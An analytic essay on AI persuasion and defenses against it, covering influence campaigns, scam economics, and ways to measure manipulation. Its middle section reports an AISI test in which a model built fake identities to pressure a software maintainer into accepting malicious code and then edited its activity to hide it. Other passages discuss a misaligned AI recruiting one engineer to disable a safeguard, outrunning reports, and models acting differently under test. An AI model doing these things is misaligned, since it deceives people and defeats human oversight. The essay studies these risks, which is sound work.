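Low engagement is reassuring only if the campaigns that investigators find are typical of the rest. Suppose there are 80 clumsy campaigns and 20 effective ones, and investigators catch half of the clumsy ones but only a tenth of the effective ones. They will publish 42 cases, two of them effective. Readers will conclude that about 5% of campaigns work, when the true figure is 20%.

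How investigators found some of these campaigns suggests that the problem is real. Dark Clark, the most successful campaign in the table, came to light partly because its operators used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that this shed light on campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia. An Iranian campaign in the same disclosure invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. Its social media comments attracted little attention, but one of the outlets had almost 2 million Facebook followers.

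An operator can also avoid AI companies' monitoring by running an open model on its own computers. The Chinese reports mentioned local use of DeepSeek and Qwen, and OpenAI learned of it only because someone wanted help with editing. Other operators use several companies' models. In 2025, Anthropic exposed a for-hire campaign in which its model Claude wrote comments and decided when fake accounts should like or share other people's posts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) linked the campaign to an actor that OpenAI had already disrupted, so a ban by one company may send an operator to another.

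Success can also make a campaign easier to find. A false claim that spreads widely attracts fact-checkers, and a campaign with many accounts has more chances to make a mistake. In the example above, if investigators caught effective campaigns more often than clumsy ones, the published cases would make AI propaganda look more successful than it is. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that flooding social media with AI-written comments seldom works, since a campaign that reached millions of people that way would be hard to hide. It is much weaker evidence about campaigns that approach people privately. OpenAI said it had too little evidence to assess the impact of one campaign's covert efforts to manipulate individuals.

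### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on the Reddit forum r/changemyview without telling its members. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to any comment that changes their view. The researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from undisclosed accounts, which broke the forum's rules.

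Some comments responded only to the post. For others, a second model first guessed the poster's age, sex, politics and other traits from their past Reddit activity. A third group imitated comments that had earned deltas. The comments also included made-up personal histories, such as being a rape survivor or a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement.

The researchers claimed in a draft of their results that the AI comments earned deltas at three to six times the rate of human comments. Personalized comments did only slightly better than generic ones (about 18% versus 17%), which is similar to the laboratory results.

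The comparison with humans is weak because the human figure covered everyone who commented, including people who made little effort, and the researchers didn't randomly assign posters to human or AI replies. A delta is also a public self-report, in a forum where changing one's mind is considered good manners. But the result is more realistic than most because the posters hadn't signed up for a study and weren't paid to read the replies. The researchers also didn't have to find an audience, because the posters had asked strangers to persuade them.

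The researchers told the forum's moderators about the experiment after it ended. The moderators informed members in April 2025, and many were furious. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university formally warned the lead researcher, and the team decided not to publish. According to the draft, no forum member had said they suspected AI wrote the comments. Reddit said it had detected many of the accounts, so the platform's checks seem to have worked better than the readers' judgment.

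### How people are adapting

Some propagandists now try to hide signs of AI, which suggests they think readers or editors are looking for those signs. Operators in both Trolling Stone and No Bell published AI-written articles without the long dashes that people associate with ChatGPT. Removing the dashes left one No Bell text garbled, and the operator also asked for writing in the style of a human journalist. The Burke Institute's operators told ChatGPT to hide any clue that they were Russian. Such signs will probably stop being useful to readers as quickly as spelling mistakes did.

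Relying on sources with a good record should last longer, and some evidence suggests that people do this when they worry about AI. In a 2025 experiment with the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung, the economist Filipe Campante and colleagues showed some readers how hard it is to distinguish real images from AI-generated ones. Those readers came to trust the news less, including this newspaper's, but their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5%. Apparently, a source can become more valuable to people even as they trust it less, if they trust the alternatives even less.

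Propagandists can respond by getting into the trusted sources, which was the purpose of the fake journalists and think tanks. No Bell's articles often appeared under the name of Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with a doctorate from the University of Bergen. OpenAI found the name on 53 articles but no trace of him in the university's library or Norway's national research database. The editors could have done the same search in a few minutes. OpenAI also used ordinary searches to check a sample of 36 articles from the Burke Institute's website, and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Readers who sensibly stick to familiar outlets depend on those outlets to make such checks.

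It is hard to tell whether people are becoming more accurate or only more distrustful. The Süddeutsche Zeitung experiment measured trust and visits, so it can't show whether readers got better at recognizing false news. The experiments on inoculation and warnings were more encouraging, but their participants had received specific help. Members of r/changemyview had only their everyday experience of AI, and they don't seem to have noticed the Zurich accounts.

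## Why protecting the average person may not stop the recruitment of a few

Most persuasion experiments report average effects. The average matters to a campaign trying to swing an election, because it has to change thousands of votes, and anything that makes typical voters harder to persuade hinders it. Other goals require persuading only one person or a few. A gang that wants a company's customer records needs one employee who can open them, and a misaligned AI might need one engineer to switch off a safeguard. Such a persuader can fail with almost everyone and still reach its goal. Its chances depend on tail persuadability, the susceptibility of the few people who are far easier to influence than average.

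### The arithmetic of a single success

If a persuader contacts *n* people and each has a chance *p* of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Suppose the persuader contacts 500,000 people and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of agreeing. On average five will agree, and the chance of at least one is about 99%. The table compares this with an invented political campaign that contacts the same number of people and would change 10,000 votes if nobody defended against it:

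| Share of successes a defense prevents | Votes changed | Chance of at least one recruit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 99% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 39% |
| 99% | 100 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 10 | 0.5% |

If the election is decided by 5,000 votes, a defense that blocks 90% of otherwise successful persuasion attempts protects the result, but it still leaves the recruiter a better than one in three chance of gaining at least one recruit. Even against the 99% defense, the recruiter can bring that chance back up to 39% by approaching 5 million people instead of 500,000.

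The formula assumes that people decide independently of one another, which is rarely quite true. A news story about the scheme could put everyone off at once. Suppose this happens in half of campaigns, and in the other half each person has a 1 in 50,000 chance of agreeing. The average is still five recruits per campaign, but the chance of getting at least one falls from 99% to about 50%.

The table also assumes that a defense protects the easiest targets as well as it protects everyone else. A warning can halve a persuader's average effect without helping the few people who would agree to almost anything. If the five likely recruits ignore the warning, the recruiter's chances don't change, however careful the other 499,995 people become.

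Persuasion experiments are far too small to show whether an AI could recruit a few people out of a large population. If nobody in a study of *N* people does something, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*N*, at the 95% confidence level. Hackenburg and colleagues' four experiments had 6,923 participants. Even if every participant had refused some extreme request, the true rate of agreement could have been as high as about 1 in 2,300. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 participants, all of them refusing.

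### Why scammers tell implausible stories

Scammers have long had to find a few susceptible people in a large population. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley used this problem to explain why so many scam emails are absurd. Most people find a stranger's offer of a share in a West African fortune comical, and a scammer could easily invent something more believable.

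Sending a scam email costs almost nothing, but a person has to keep up a long correspondence with anyone who replies. That work is wasted if the target chats for two weeks and then backs out. An absurd story makes skeptical people delete the email immediately, so the people who reply are unusually likely to pay.

Herley calls the share of people who would pay the density of victims, *d*. If a scammer makes a profit of *G* on each person who pays and loses *C* on each who doesn't, approaching everyone is worthwhile only when

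*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

For example, if 1 person in 100 would pay, the profit from each person who pays has to be more than 99 times the cost of each failed attempt.

A scammer who can't afford to approach everyone has to guess who will pay, and guessing gets much harder when victims are rare. Scammers need to find many victims to learn what a good target looks like, but they can't do that profitably until they can already recognize one. Herley calculates that if victims become ten times rarer, a scammer can end up finding a thousand times fewer of them.

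### What changes when conversation is nearly free

Suppose a scammer can send either of two emails to a million people. The absurd one gets 100 replies, and 10 of those people eventually pay $1,000 each. The believable one gets 10,000 replies, and 50 people pay. These numbers are invented, but they show how the cost of conversation changes the choice:

| Email | Replies | Victims | Profit at $50 per conversation | Profit at 50 cents per conversation |
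|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absurd | 100 | 10 | $5,000 | −$50 + $10,000 = $9,950 |
| Believable | 10,000 | 50 | −$450,000 | $45,000 |

A scammer who pays people to write the replies is better off sending an absurd email, but one who uses AI is better off sending a believable email and will find five times as many victims. The additional victims aren't especially gullible, since they would have laughed at the absurd story. Scammers didn't try a more believable one on them because of the cost of labor.

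By Herley's formula, if each conversation costs $50, a scam makes a profit only when more than 1 in 20 of the people who reply end up paying. At 50 cents, the threshold falls to 1 in 2,000, and at one cent, to 1 in 100,000. When conversations are cheap, the scammer can also afford to learn from failures, and so may get better at recognizing likely victims.

Using AI to write a scammer's replies also weakens a defense that Herley proposes, which is to deliberately create false positives by having people answer scammers and waste their time. In the example, it would take 100 time-wasters to wipe out the profit on the absurd email when humans write the replies, but 90,000 to wipe out the profit on the believable email when AI writes them. Defenders could use AI to produce that many, but the scammer would then have some reason to build a filter for fake victims.

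Talking to victims is only part of a scammer's work. Herley points out that thieves can steal passwords by the million but still have to recruit and manage "mules", the people who move the stolen money. In a later paper, *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) argues that trying to stop every possible attack is the wrong approach to crime against ordinary internet users, because those criminals have to expect a profit and need methods that scale. But he accepts that approach for high-assurance settings, which would surely include a laboratory with a dangerous AI system. His 2012 model has a similar exception for an attacker with unlimited resources who places unlimited value on each success, and who will therefore attack everyone. A hostile government or a misaligned AI looking for one indispensable helper could come closer to this than any fraud gang.

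### Evidence about the most susceptible people

Fraudsters seem to think that people who have fallen for one scam are good targets for another. Herley suggests that victims of Nigerian scams may be more likely to fall for an offer to recover their money, and the Cambodian operation that posed as law firms made this offer.

A past victim would be valuable to a scammer because the first scam helps identify people who are susceptible. Suppose 1% of people fall for a given kind of scam 20% of the time, and everyone else falls for it 0.1% of the time. The average rate is then about 0.3%. But two thirds of the victims come from the susceptible 1%, so a scammer who approaches past victims with a similar scam will succeed about 13% of the time, or 45 times as often as with strangers.

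Criminals target past victims, but that doesn't prove people differ this much. Criminals already have these victims' phone numbers and know something about their finances. Losing a lot of money can also make someone desperate enough to take a risk they would once have refused, in which case the first fraud created the weakness. Either way, a bank can give known victims extra protection, such as a longer delay on large payments, without imposing it on all customers.

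Delusions that develop or deepen during conversations with a chatbot are another possible sign that some people are unusually susceptible to manipulation. A delusion is a false belief held despite clear evidence against it, and is a common symptom of psychosis, in which a person loses touch with reality. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* lists AI-associated psychosis and self-harm among the most severe consequences of AI manipulation. It also warns that chatbots that learn to please may reinforce what their users already believe. If someone says that strangers are sending them coded messages, their friends will probably express some doubt, but an agreeable chatbot might help them interpret the messages.

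### The case of Jaswant Singh Chail

On Christmas Day 2021, police found Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told an officer he was there to kill the queen. The New Daily (2023) reports that he wanted revenge for the 1919 Jallianwala Bagh massacre, when British troops fired on a crowd of thousands of Indians in Amritsar. He had thought about the killing since adolescence and had told only "Sarai", a girlfriend he had created on the chatbot app Replika. Commentators often cite the case as an example of a chatbot encouraging violence.

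Chail's mental health makes the chatbot's influence hard to judge. The BBC (2023) reported that he described his relationship with Sarai as emotional and sexual, and that he also heard voices and had imaginary friends, which began to disappear once he received medication after his arrest. Yet a psychiatrist who treated him was not struck by any evidence of psychosis. The judge noted that the psychiatric evidence conflicted on several topics (*Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*, 2023), but concluded that Chail had lost touch with reality and become psychotic (RTÉ, *Man jailed for nine years for threatening to kill queen with crossbow*). Chail began his nine-year sentence in a high-security psychiatric hospital.

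Chail had thought about the killing since adolescence, so Sarai probably didn't give him the idea. The conversations may have strengthened his resolve, but nobody can test whether he would have gone to Windsor without them. It seems important that he told no one else, because a friend or relative could have objected to the plan or called the police.

### What individual cases can't establish

Even a large collection of such cases would leave the cause uncertain. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and 2 in 10,000 of them would become psychotic in a given year anyway. Many of those 20,000 people will have discussed their delusions with the chatbot because they use it for everything else. Journalists could find hundreds of disturbing transcripts whether the chatbot had no effect or had doubled the risk and caused another 20,000 cases. The order of events can mislead too, because someone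 who is becoming ill may withdraw from friends and turn to a chatbot as a result.

To estimate how chatbot use affects the risk of psychosis, researchers would have to compare its rates among similar people who use chatbots more and less, and establish whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first. Case reports can't show how often such harm occurs, because they leave out people who had similar conversations and came to no harm, and people whose families never told anyone.

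Causing a delusion is also very different from recruiting someone. A recruiter needs someone who will carry out a particular task and keep quiet about it, and a person who has lost touch with reality may be bad at both. But nobody was trying to recruit these users, so a persuader looking for susceptible people might succeed more often than these accidents suggest.

### Access and exposure

The best reason to doubt that a persuader will find its one helper is that susceptible people seldom have useful access. The formula should count only the people who could do what the persuader needs, however many others it contacts. If 200 people in the world can switch off a certain safeguard, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one agrees is 0.2%. For the persuader to have an even chance of recruiting at least one, each person's chance of agreeing would have to be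 about 1 in 290.

That might be possible if it spent months on each one. People with access can be lonely, in debt or angry with their employers like anyone else, although employers can look for some of these problems when deciding whom to trust. Many harmful tasks also need no special access. Almost anyone can forward stolen money, collect a package or buy a crossbow, and for those tasks the relevant number may well be in the millions.

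Each approach also risks exposure. Suppose a persuader contacts people one at a time, and each is a hundred times more likely to report it to someone who can shut it down (1 in 1,000) than to agree (1 in 100,000). If the campaign continues until one of these things happens, the chance that it finds a helper first is

0.00001 / (0.00001 + 0.001) ≈ 1%

So a modest rate of effective reporting can stop an attempt that would otherwise be almost certain to succeed. But the calculation assumes that the AI contacts people one by one. An AI that approached all 500,000 within an hour could finish before anyone read the first report. It could also begin with harmless conversation and make its request only to people who seemed receptive. If it asked 500 people, there would be about a 60% chance that none of them reported it.

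### An AI system that pressured a software maintainer

In July 2026, during a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an AI model tried to manipulate a person with useful access. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It deliberately gave the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 runs, models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. Nine of those runs involved Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

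In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

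AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. AISI couldn't be certain when the model understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, 2026) later replayed the situation in simulations. The model often went ahead with the attack even when it said, if asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person.

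### Requiring two people to agree

An organization can require two people to approve anything dangerous, so that it doesn't depend on one person's vigilance. If a persuader has a 1% chance of deceiving each of them, and their decisions are independent, it has a 0.01% chance of deceiving both. That is a hundredfold reduction, far larger than any warning or training program achieved in the experiments.

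The number of attempts still matters. A persuader that could try 1,000 separate pairs of approvers would have about a 10% chance of deceiving at least one pair, though it would almost certainly deceive at least one of 1,000 people who could each act alone. Approvers may also become less careful because they expect a colleague to catch any mistake. If this raised the chance of deceiving each of them from 1% to 3%, the chance of deceiving both would rise from 0.01% to 0.09%, which is still much safer than relying on one person.

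A larger problem is that the two decisions may not be independent, especially if the same persuader has reached both people. If *p* is the chance of deceiving each approver and *ρ* is the correlation between their decisions (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they always match), the chance of deceiving both is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 1%, this gives:

| Correlation between the approvers | Chance that both are deceived |
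|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% |
| 0.5 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 1% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes it eleven times as likely that both approvers will fail, although getting past two is still about nine times as hard as getting past one. In the recruitment example, a shared reaction to the news helped the defenders because the persuader needed only one success among many people. Here, anything that makes approvers fail together helps the persuader, who needs all of them to fail.

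Approvers who rely on the same AI model or have had the same training may fall for the same story. Once convinced, the first approver might also vouch for the request to the second, who has more reason to trust a colleague than a machine.

Fake identities make one persuader look like several people who have separately reached the same opinion. Apparent agreement like this can be powerful. In Solomon Asch's experiments, people gave an obviously wrong answer about a third of the time when everyone else in the room had given it, but only 5% to 10% of the time when one other person disagreed. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, 65% of participants obeyed orders to give what they thought were electric shocks up to the maximum voltage, but only 10% did so after seeing two others refuse. One real colleague who is free to disagree may therefore offer a good deal of protection against a crowd of invented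 supporters.

Organizations can help keep approvers independent by having the second approver examine the original request before hearing the first one's opinion, and use a different AI model or none. They can also choose the second approver at random after someone makes the request. If there are 20 candidates, a persuader that wants to influence the second approver in advance has to work on all of them, and any of the 20 might report it.

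## How the balance between persuaders and defenses could be measured

To find out whether persuaders or defenses are gaining, researchers have to measure how a defense's effect changes as the persuader improves. If AI models shift opinions by 10 points one year and 14 the next, persuaders haven't necessarily gained on defenses, because warnings and detectors may have improved by even more. Finding that a warning halves a persuader's effect isn't enough either, because the same warning might do much less against next year's model.

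### Testing several persuaders against several defenses

A factorial experiment, which tests every combination of two or more factors, could vary both the persuader (say, three generations of AI model) and the defense (say, nothing, a warning, a live alert or a 24-hour wait before acting). Researchers would randomly assign participants to the combinations and use the same topics throughout. Each combination would supply one point on a contest success function for persuasion.

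In this invented example, the columns show how many points each model shifts opinions under three conditions:

| Persuader | No defense | Warning that always halves the effect | Warning that weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (oldest) | 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 (50% removed) |
| Model B | 8 | 4.0 | 5.2 (35% removed) |
| Model C (newest) | 16 | 8.0 | 12.8 (20% removed) |

Even if a warning always halves the persuasive effect, the remaining effect grows from 2 points to 8 as the unwarned effect grows from 4 to 16. Model C then moves warned people as far as Model B moves unwarned people. If the warning weakens until it removes only a fifth of Model C's effect, 12.8 points remain. The number of points removed still rises from 2 to 3.2, so a study that reported only this number would make a failing defense appear to improve.

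If a persuader's effect without a defense is *E* and the defense removes a share *d* of it, the remaining effect is

*R* = *E*(1 − *d*)

Each time *E* doubles, the share that gets through has to halve to keep *R* constant. In the example, the warning would have to remove 75% of Model B's effect and 87.5% of Model C's.

The choice between percentages and points also matters with real data. When Orchinik and Rand averaged percentages across topics, their warning removed about half of the attitude change. When they averaged points, it removed 2.06 of the 8.42 points that unwarned people had moved, or 24%. The two methods weight topics differently, and the 8.42 estimate is very uncertain (confidence interval 0.50 to 16.34), so neither percentage is simply wrong. But a study comparing generations should publish the result for every combination.

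The experiment should also include people who receive each defense and then chat about something unrelated. Orchinik and Rand's models mostly argued against the participant's initial view, and people who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the second time, which can look like persuasion. If attitudes move 8 points but 2 of those points would have occurred without the persuader, a warning that reduces the movement by 3 points has removed 38% of the movement but 50% of the persuasion.

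Tests should also let the persuader adapt. Researchers could test each model against each defense twice, first without preparation and then after, say, 1,000 practice conversations with people who have that defense. Defenders should get similar resources to revise the defense, or the result will mostly reflect which side put in more effort.

Measuring this balance would take many participants. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the difference between two groups of about 1,000 conversations each was uncertain by about 1.5 points either way. Testing whether a warning works less well against a newer model means comparing two such differences, which raises the uncertainty to about 2.1 points (1.5 × √2). Cutting it to 0.7 would take nine times as many conversations, or about 9,000 for each combination of chat and defense. Three models and an unrelated chat, each tested with four defenses,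 make 16 combinations, or 144,000 conversations. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* had almost 77,000 participants, so a study of this size is conceivable, but it would make sense to begin with one warning and two models that differ greatly in ability.

Researchers could also retest an old model every year with the same instructions and new participants. If its effect kept falling, the public would probably be learning to resist. Companies retire their models, so this would work best with an open model that researchers can store and run themselves.

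### What each measure misses

Opinion change is only one possible outcome, and it can't test a defense such as a payment delay. No single alternative covers everything either:

| Measure | What it tracks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining effect | How far people with the defense still move | The number of attempts, and whether anyone comes to harm |
| Attacker's cost per success | Whether an attack is still worth making | Attackers who don't need a profit, and the size of each loss |
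| Defender's cost per harm prevented | Whether a defense is worth its price | Harm that moves to someone else |
| Time from new tactic to countermeasure | How long attackers can use a tactic freely | How often new tactics appear, and tactics nobody notices |
| False alarms | Honest messages that a defense blocks or discredits | How much each mistake matters |
| Success among the most susceptible | Protection for the easiest targets | Whether a persuader can find them, and whether they have useful access |

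AI can lower the cost of persuasion much more than it raises persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues paid canvassers £140 an hour, so a typical 14-minute conversation would cost about £33. Their AI was roughly twice as persuasive as the canvassers. If an AI conversation cost 10p (an invented price), an attacker would get about 660 times as much persuasion per pound, with a factor of about 330 coming from the lower price and a factor of two from the AI's greater persuasiveness.

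The defender's cost per harm prevented can look too low if harm counted as prevented has only moved elsewhere. For example, some fraud may have moved to foreign accounts after Britain's refund rule took effect.

Response time alone can also be misleading, because it leaves out how often new tactics appear. The average number of tactics in use without a countermeasure is the rate at which new ones appear multiplied by the average time each goes unanswered. If scammers invent one a month and defenders take three months to respond, about three are unanswered at any time. If AI helps scammers invent one a week and helps defenders respond in a month, about four are unanswered, even though defenders respond three times faster.

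The most susceptible people are the hardest to study. Averages can hide large changes. Among Hackenburg and colleagues' participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the various groups of human persuaders. The researchers also compared results by age, politics and other characteristics, but even a highly persuadable group's result is an average over many people. A single large change doesn't show that someone is susceptible, because they may just have found that conversation convincing or moved the response slider carelessly. Repeated tests can help separate these possibilities. Participants in the attitude experiments held about four conversations each, so researchers could check whether the same people's attitudes kept changing the most.

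### How developers and governments test for manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the severe risks it tests for (Google DeepMind, 2025). Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model crosses the threshold for this risk if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". It must also be reasonable to expect the change to cause additional severe harm, compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory and sets a lower "alert threshold" to give itself some warning. The threshold applies to people misusing a model, while for misaligned models Google instead assesses stealth and how well a model understands its own situation.

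Google also recommended protecting such a model from theft at the same security level as models that greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because manipulation does harm more slowly and partly because of "the viability of social defenses". Google is therefore already assuming that defenses can cope, and a factorial experiment could test that assumption.

Akbulut and colleagues describe the method behind Google's tests. Their nine studies had 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant gave an opinion on a public policy, an investment or a health supplement, then either chatted with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards they could act on their opinion, for example by signing a petition or staking a small bonus on the investment. A separate AI model counted manipulative tactics in the policy conversations, after the researchers had checked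 its judgments against people's.

Gemini's advantage over the cards was largest for investments and smallest for health. When the researchers gave it a hidden goal but didn't tell it to manipulate, it was worse than the health cards at strengthening people's existing views. This may be partly because the health cards posed as reviews from a focus group, which made them unusually persuasive. The same model can therefore look dangerous or harmless depending on what it is compared with. Results also differed clearly between India and the two Western countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a model that passes a test in one country may not pass it in another.

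Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model was more effective at manipulation than the non-AI material, showed no significant gain over earlier models and stayed below the alert threshold. This is mildly reassuring about the persuader but does not show whether any defense was becoming more or less effective. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again includes a manipulation assessment, with independent outside testing. Its sections on how well safeguards hold up cover cyberattacks and weapons such as biological ones, but not manipulation.

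OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 as a category in its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the severe risks it tests for. It said it would instead handle persuasion through its rules on how models behave and how customers may use them, and by investigating misuse. This is defensible because the harm from a persuasive model depends heavily on who uses it and whom they can reach. But investigations of banned accounts can't replace regular tests of how persuasive each new model is.

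The UK AI Security Institute relies mainly on experiments with real people. Hackenburg and colleagues' study, a collaboration between the institute and Oxford, included several generations of persuader, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, but none of the listeners received a defense. Warning a random half of the listeners would have made it a small factorial experiment. In China, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) lists persuasion and manipulation among seven critical areas of risk.

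Any such test can also give misleading results if the model recognizes it as a test. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities may go unnoticed before release. A model that recognizes a manipulation test might manipulate less often than it would in real use. If it deliberately holds back, the test would also understate how persuasive it is.

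### Simulated people as test subjects

Recruiting thousands of people for every new model is slow and expensive, so some researchers have a language model play the target. With simulated targets, they can afford to test every combination of conditions in a large factorial experiment without putting anyone's savings at risk.

Simulated participants may not react as people do. When Akbulut and colleagues simulated conversations about public policy, the persuader used manipulative tactics more often than it did with real participants. The researchers think this was probably because the simulated participants behaved differently. So a simulation can misrepresent the persuader's behavior, whether or not it accurately predicts changes in belief.

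*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* provides more encouraging evidence that a model can partly predict what persuades real people. A model trained to pick the most persuasive reply made a small persuader clearly more effective with them, but it helped leading commercial models much less. The commercial models' replies may already have been close to the best available, or the predictions may have been too crude to improve them. If the predictions were too crude, simulated listeners will be least reliable for the persuaders that matter most.

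When researchers compare generations of models, if both the persuader and the simulated target run on the newest model, a higher score could mean a better persuader or a more agreeable target. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the target fixed, then checking its predictions against new experiments with people. Even a simulation that gets the average right could miss the danger to a few people. An average shift of 14 points might mean that everyone moves 14 points, or that most people hardly move and a few change their minds completely.

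### Ethical limits on testing

Researchers can't ethically let an AI try to take someone's savings to find out whether it could. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause real harm in an experiment, so they invented the charities, funds and supplements and put only small bonuses at risk. They also stopped participants from leaving the browser window, because anyone who searched for the charities would have found that they didn't exist. This was sensible for the experiment, but it removed one of the best defenses people have, checking a claim elsewhere.

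Afterwards, participants had to watch a video and read a text explaining the deception, and pass a quiz on it. This protects them, but it also prevents researchers from learning how long the manipulated beliefs would have lasted.

Consent creates a similar conflict. If researchers tell participants that an AI is about to manipulate them, the warning itself acts as a defense, even for the group meant to have none. The Zurich researchers told Reddit users nothing, which caused widespread anger. Researchers could compromise by asking people to join a study that may involve deception, without saying when or how. People who are severely lonely or prone to delusions are most at risk, but researchers would still have good reason to exclude them, and so would learn least about them.

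Letting persuaders adapt makes the research riskier, because a model trained to get past warnings would be useful to criminals. Researchers can keep the model and its transcripts private, but then others can't fully check the results.

Some of these problems disappear when the attacks come from real attackers. A bank could show a new payment warning to a random half of its customers for six months and compare the two groups' losses. Nobody would face an extra scam, and the customers without the warning would be no worse off than before. Staggering the introduction of Britain's refund rule might have revealed its effect in a similar way. A bank could also repeat the trial each year with the same warning to see whether the warning was becoming less effective, but this wouldn't show whether better AI was the reason.
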